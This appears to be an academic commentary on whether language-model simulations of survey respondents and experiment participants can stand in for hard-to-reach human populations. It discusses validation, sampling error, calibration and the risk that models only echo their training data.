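Kozlowski and Evans suggest that agreement between simulated and human data in one setting may justify simulation in others where human data are difficult or impossible to obtain. Examples include elites, small minorities, people from the past, and riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, the 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. This is a good argument, since the alternative may be no data at all, and even a rough forecast can help researchers decide where to look for evidence.

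However, past agreement between simulated and human data is especially weak evidence in these cases. Researchers usually show such agreement for well-documented populations, and Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that predictions can be less accurate for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are poorly represented online.

Many of these populations are hard but not impossible to reach. If answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average from a random sample of 30 chief executives has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That is too imprecise for many purposes, but precise enough to detect a simulated average that is 8 points off. If a questionnaire is too long for anyone to finish, the researcher can give each person a random tenth of the questions and use their responses to calibrate the simulated answers to each question.

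To test whether a model can simulate people of the past, a researcher can hide one question from an old survey, simulate the answers and compare them with the real ones. A close match would be encouraging, but the model may have been trained on the survey's published results, which wouldn't exist for questions that nobody asked at the time. Researchers can also check simulated answers against letters, diaries and voting records. Experiments too dangerous to run lack even these records. If a simulated guard in a version of the Stanford prison experiment turns cruel, the model may only be repeating what textbooks say about the original guards.
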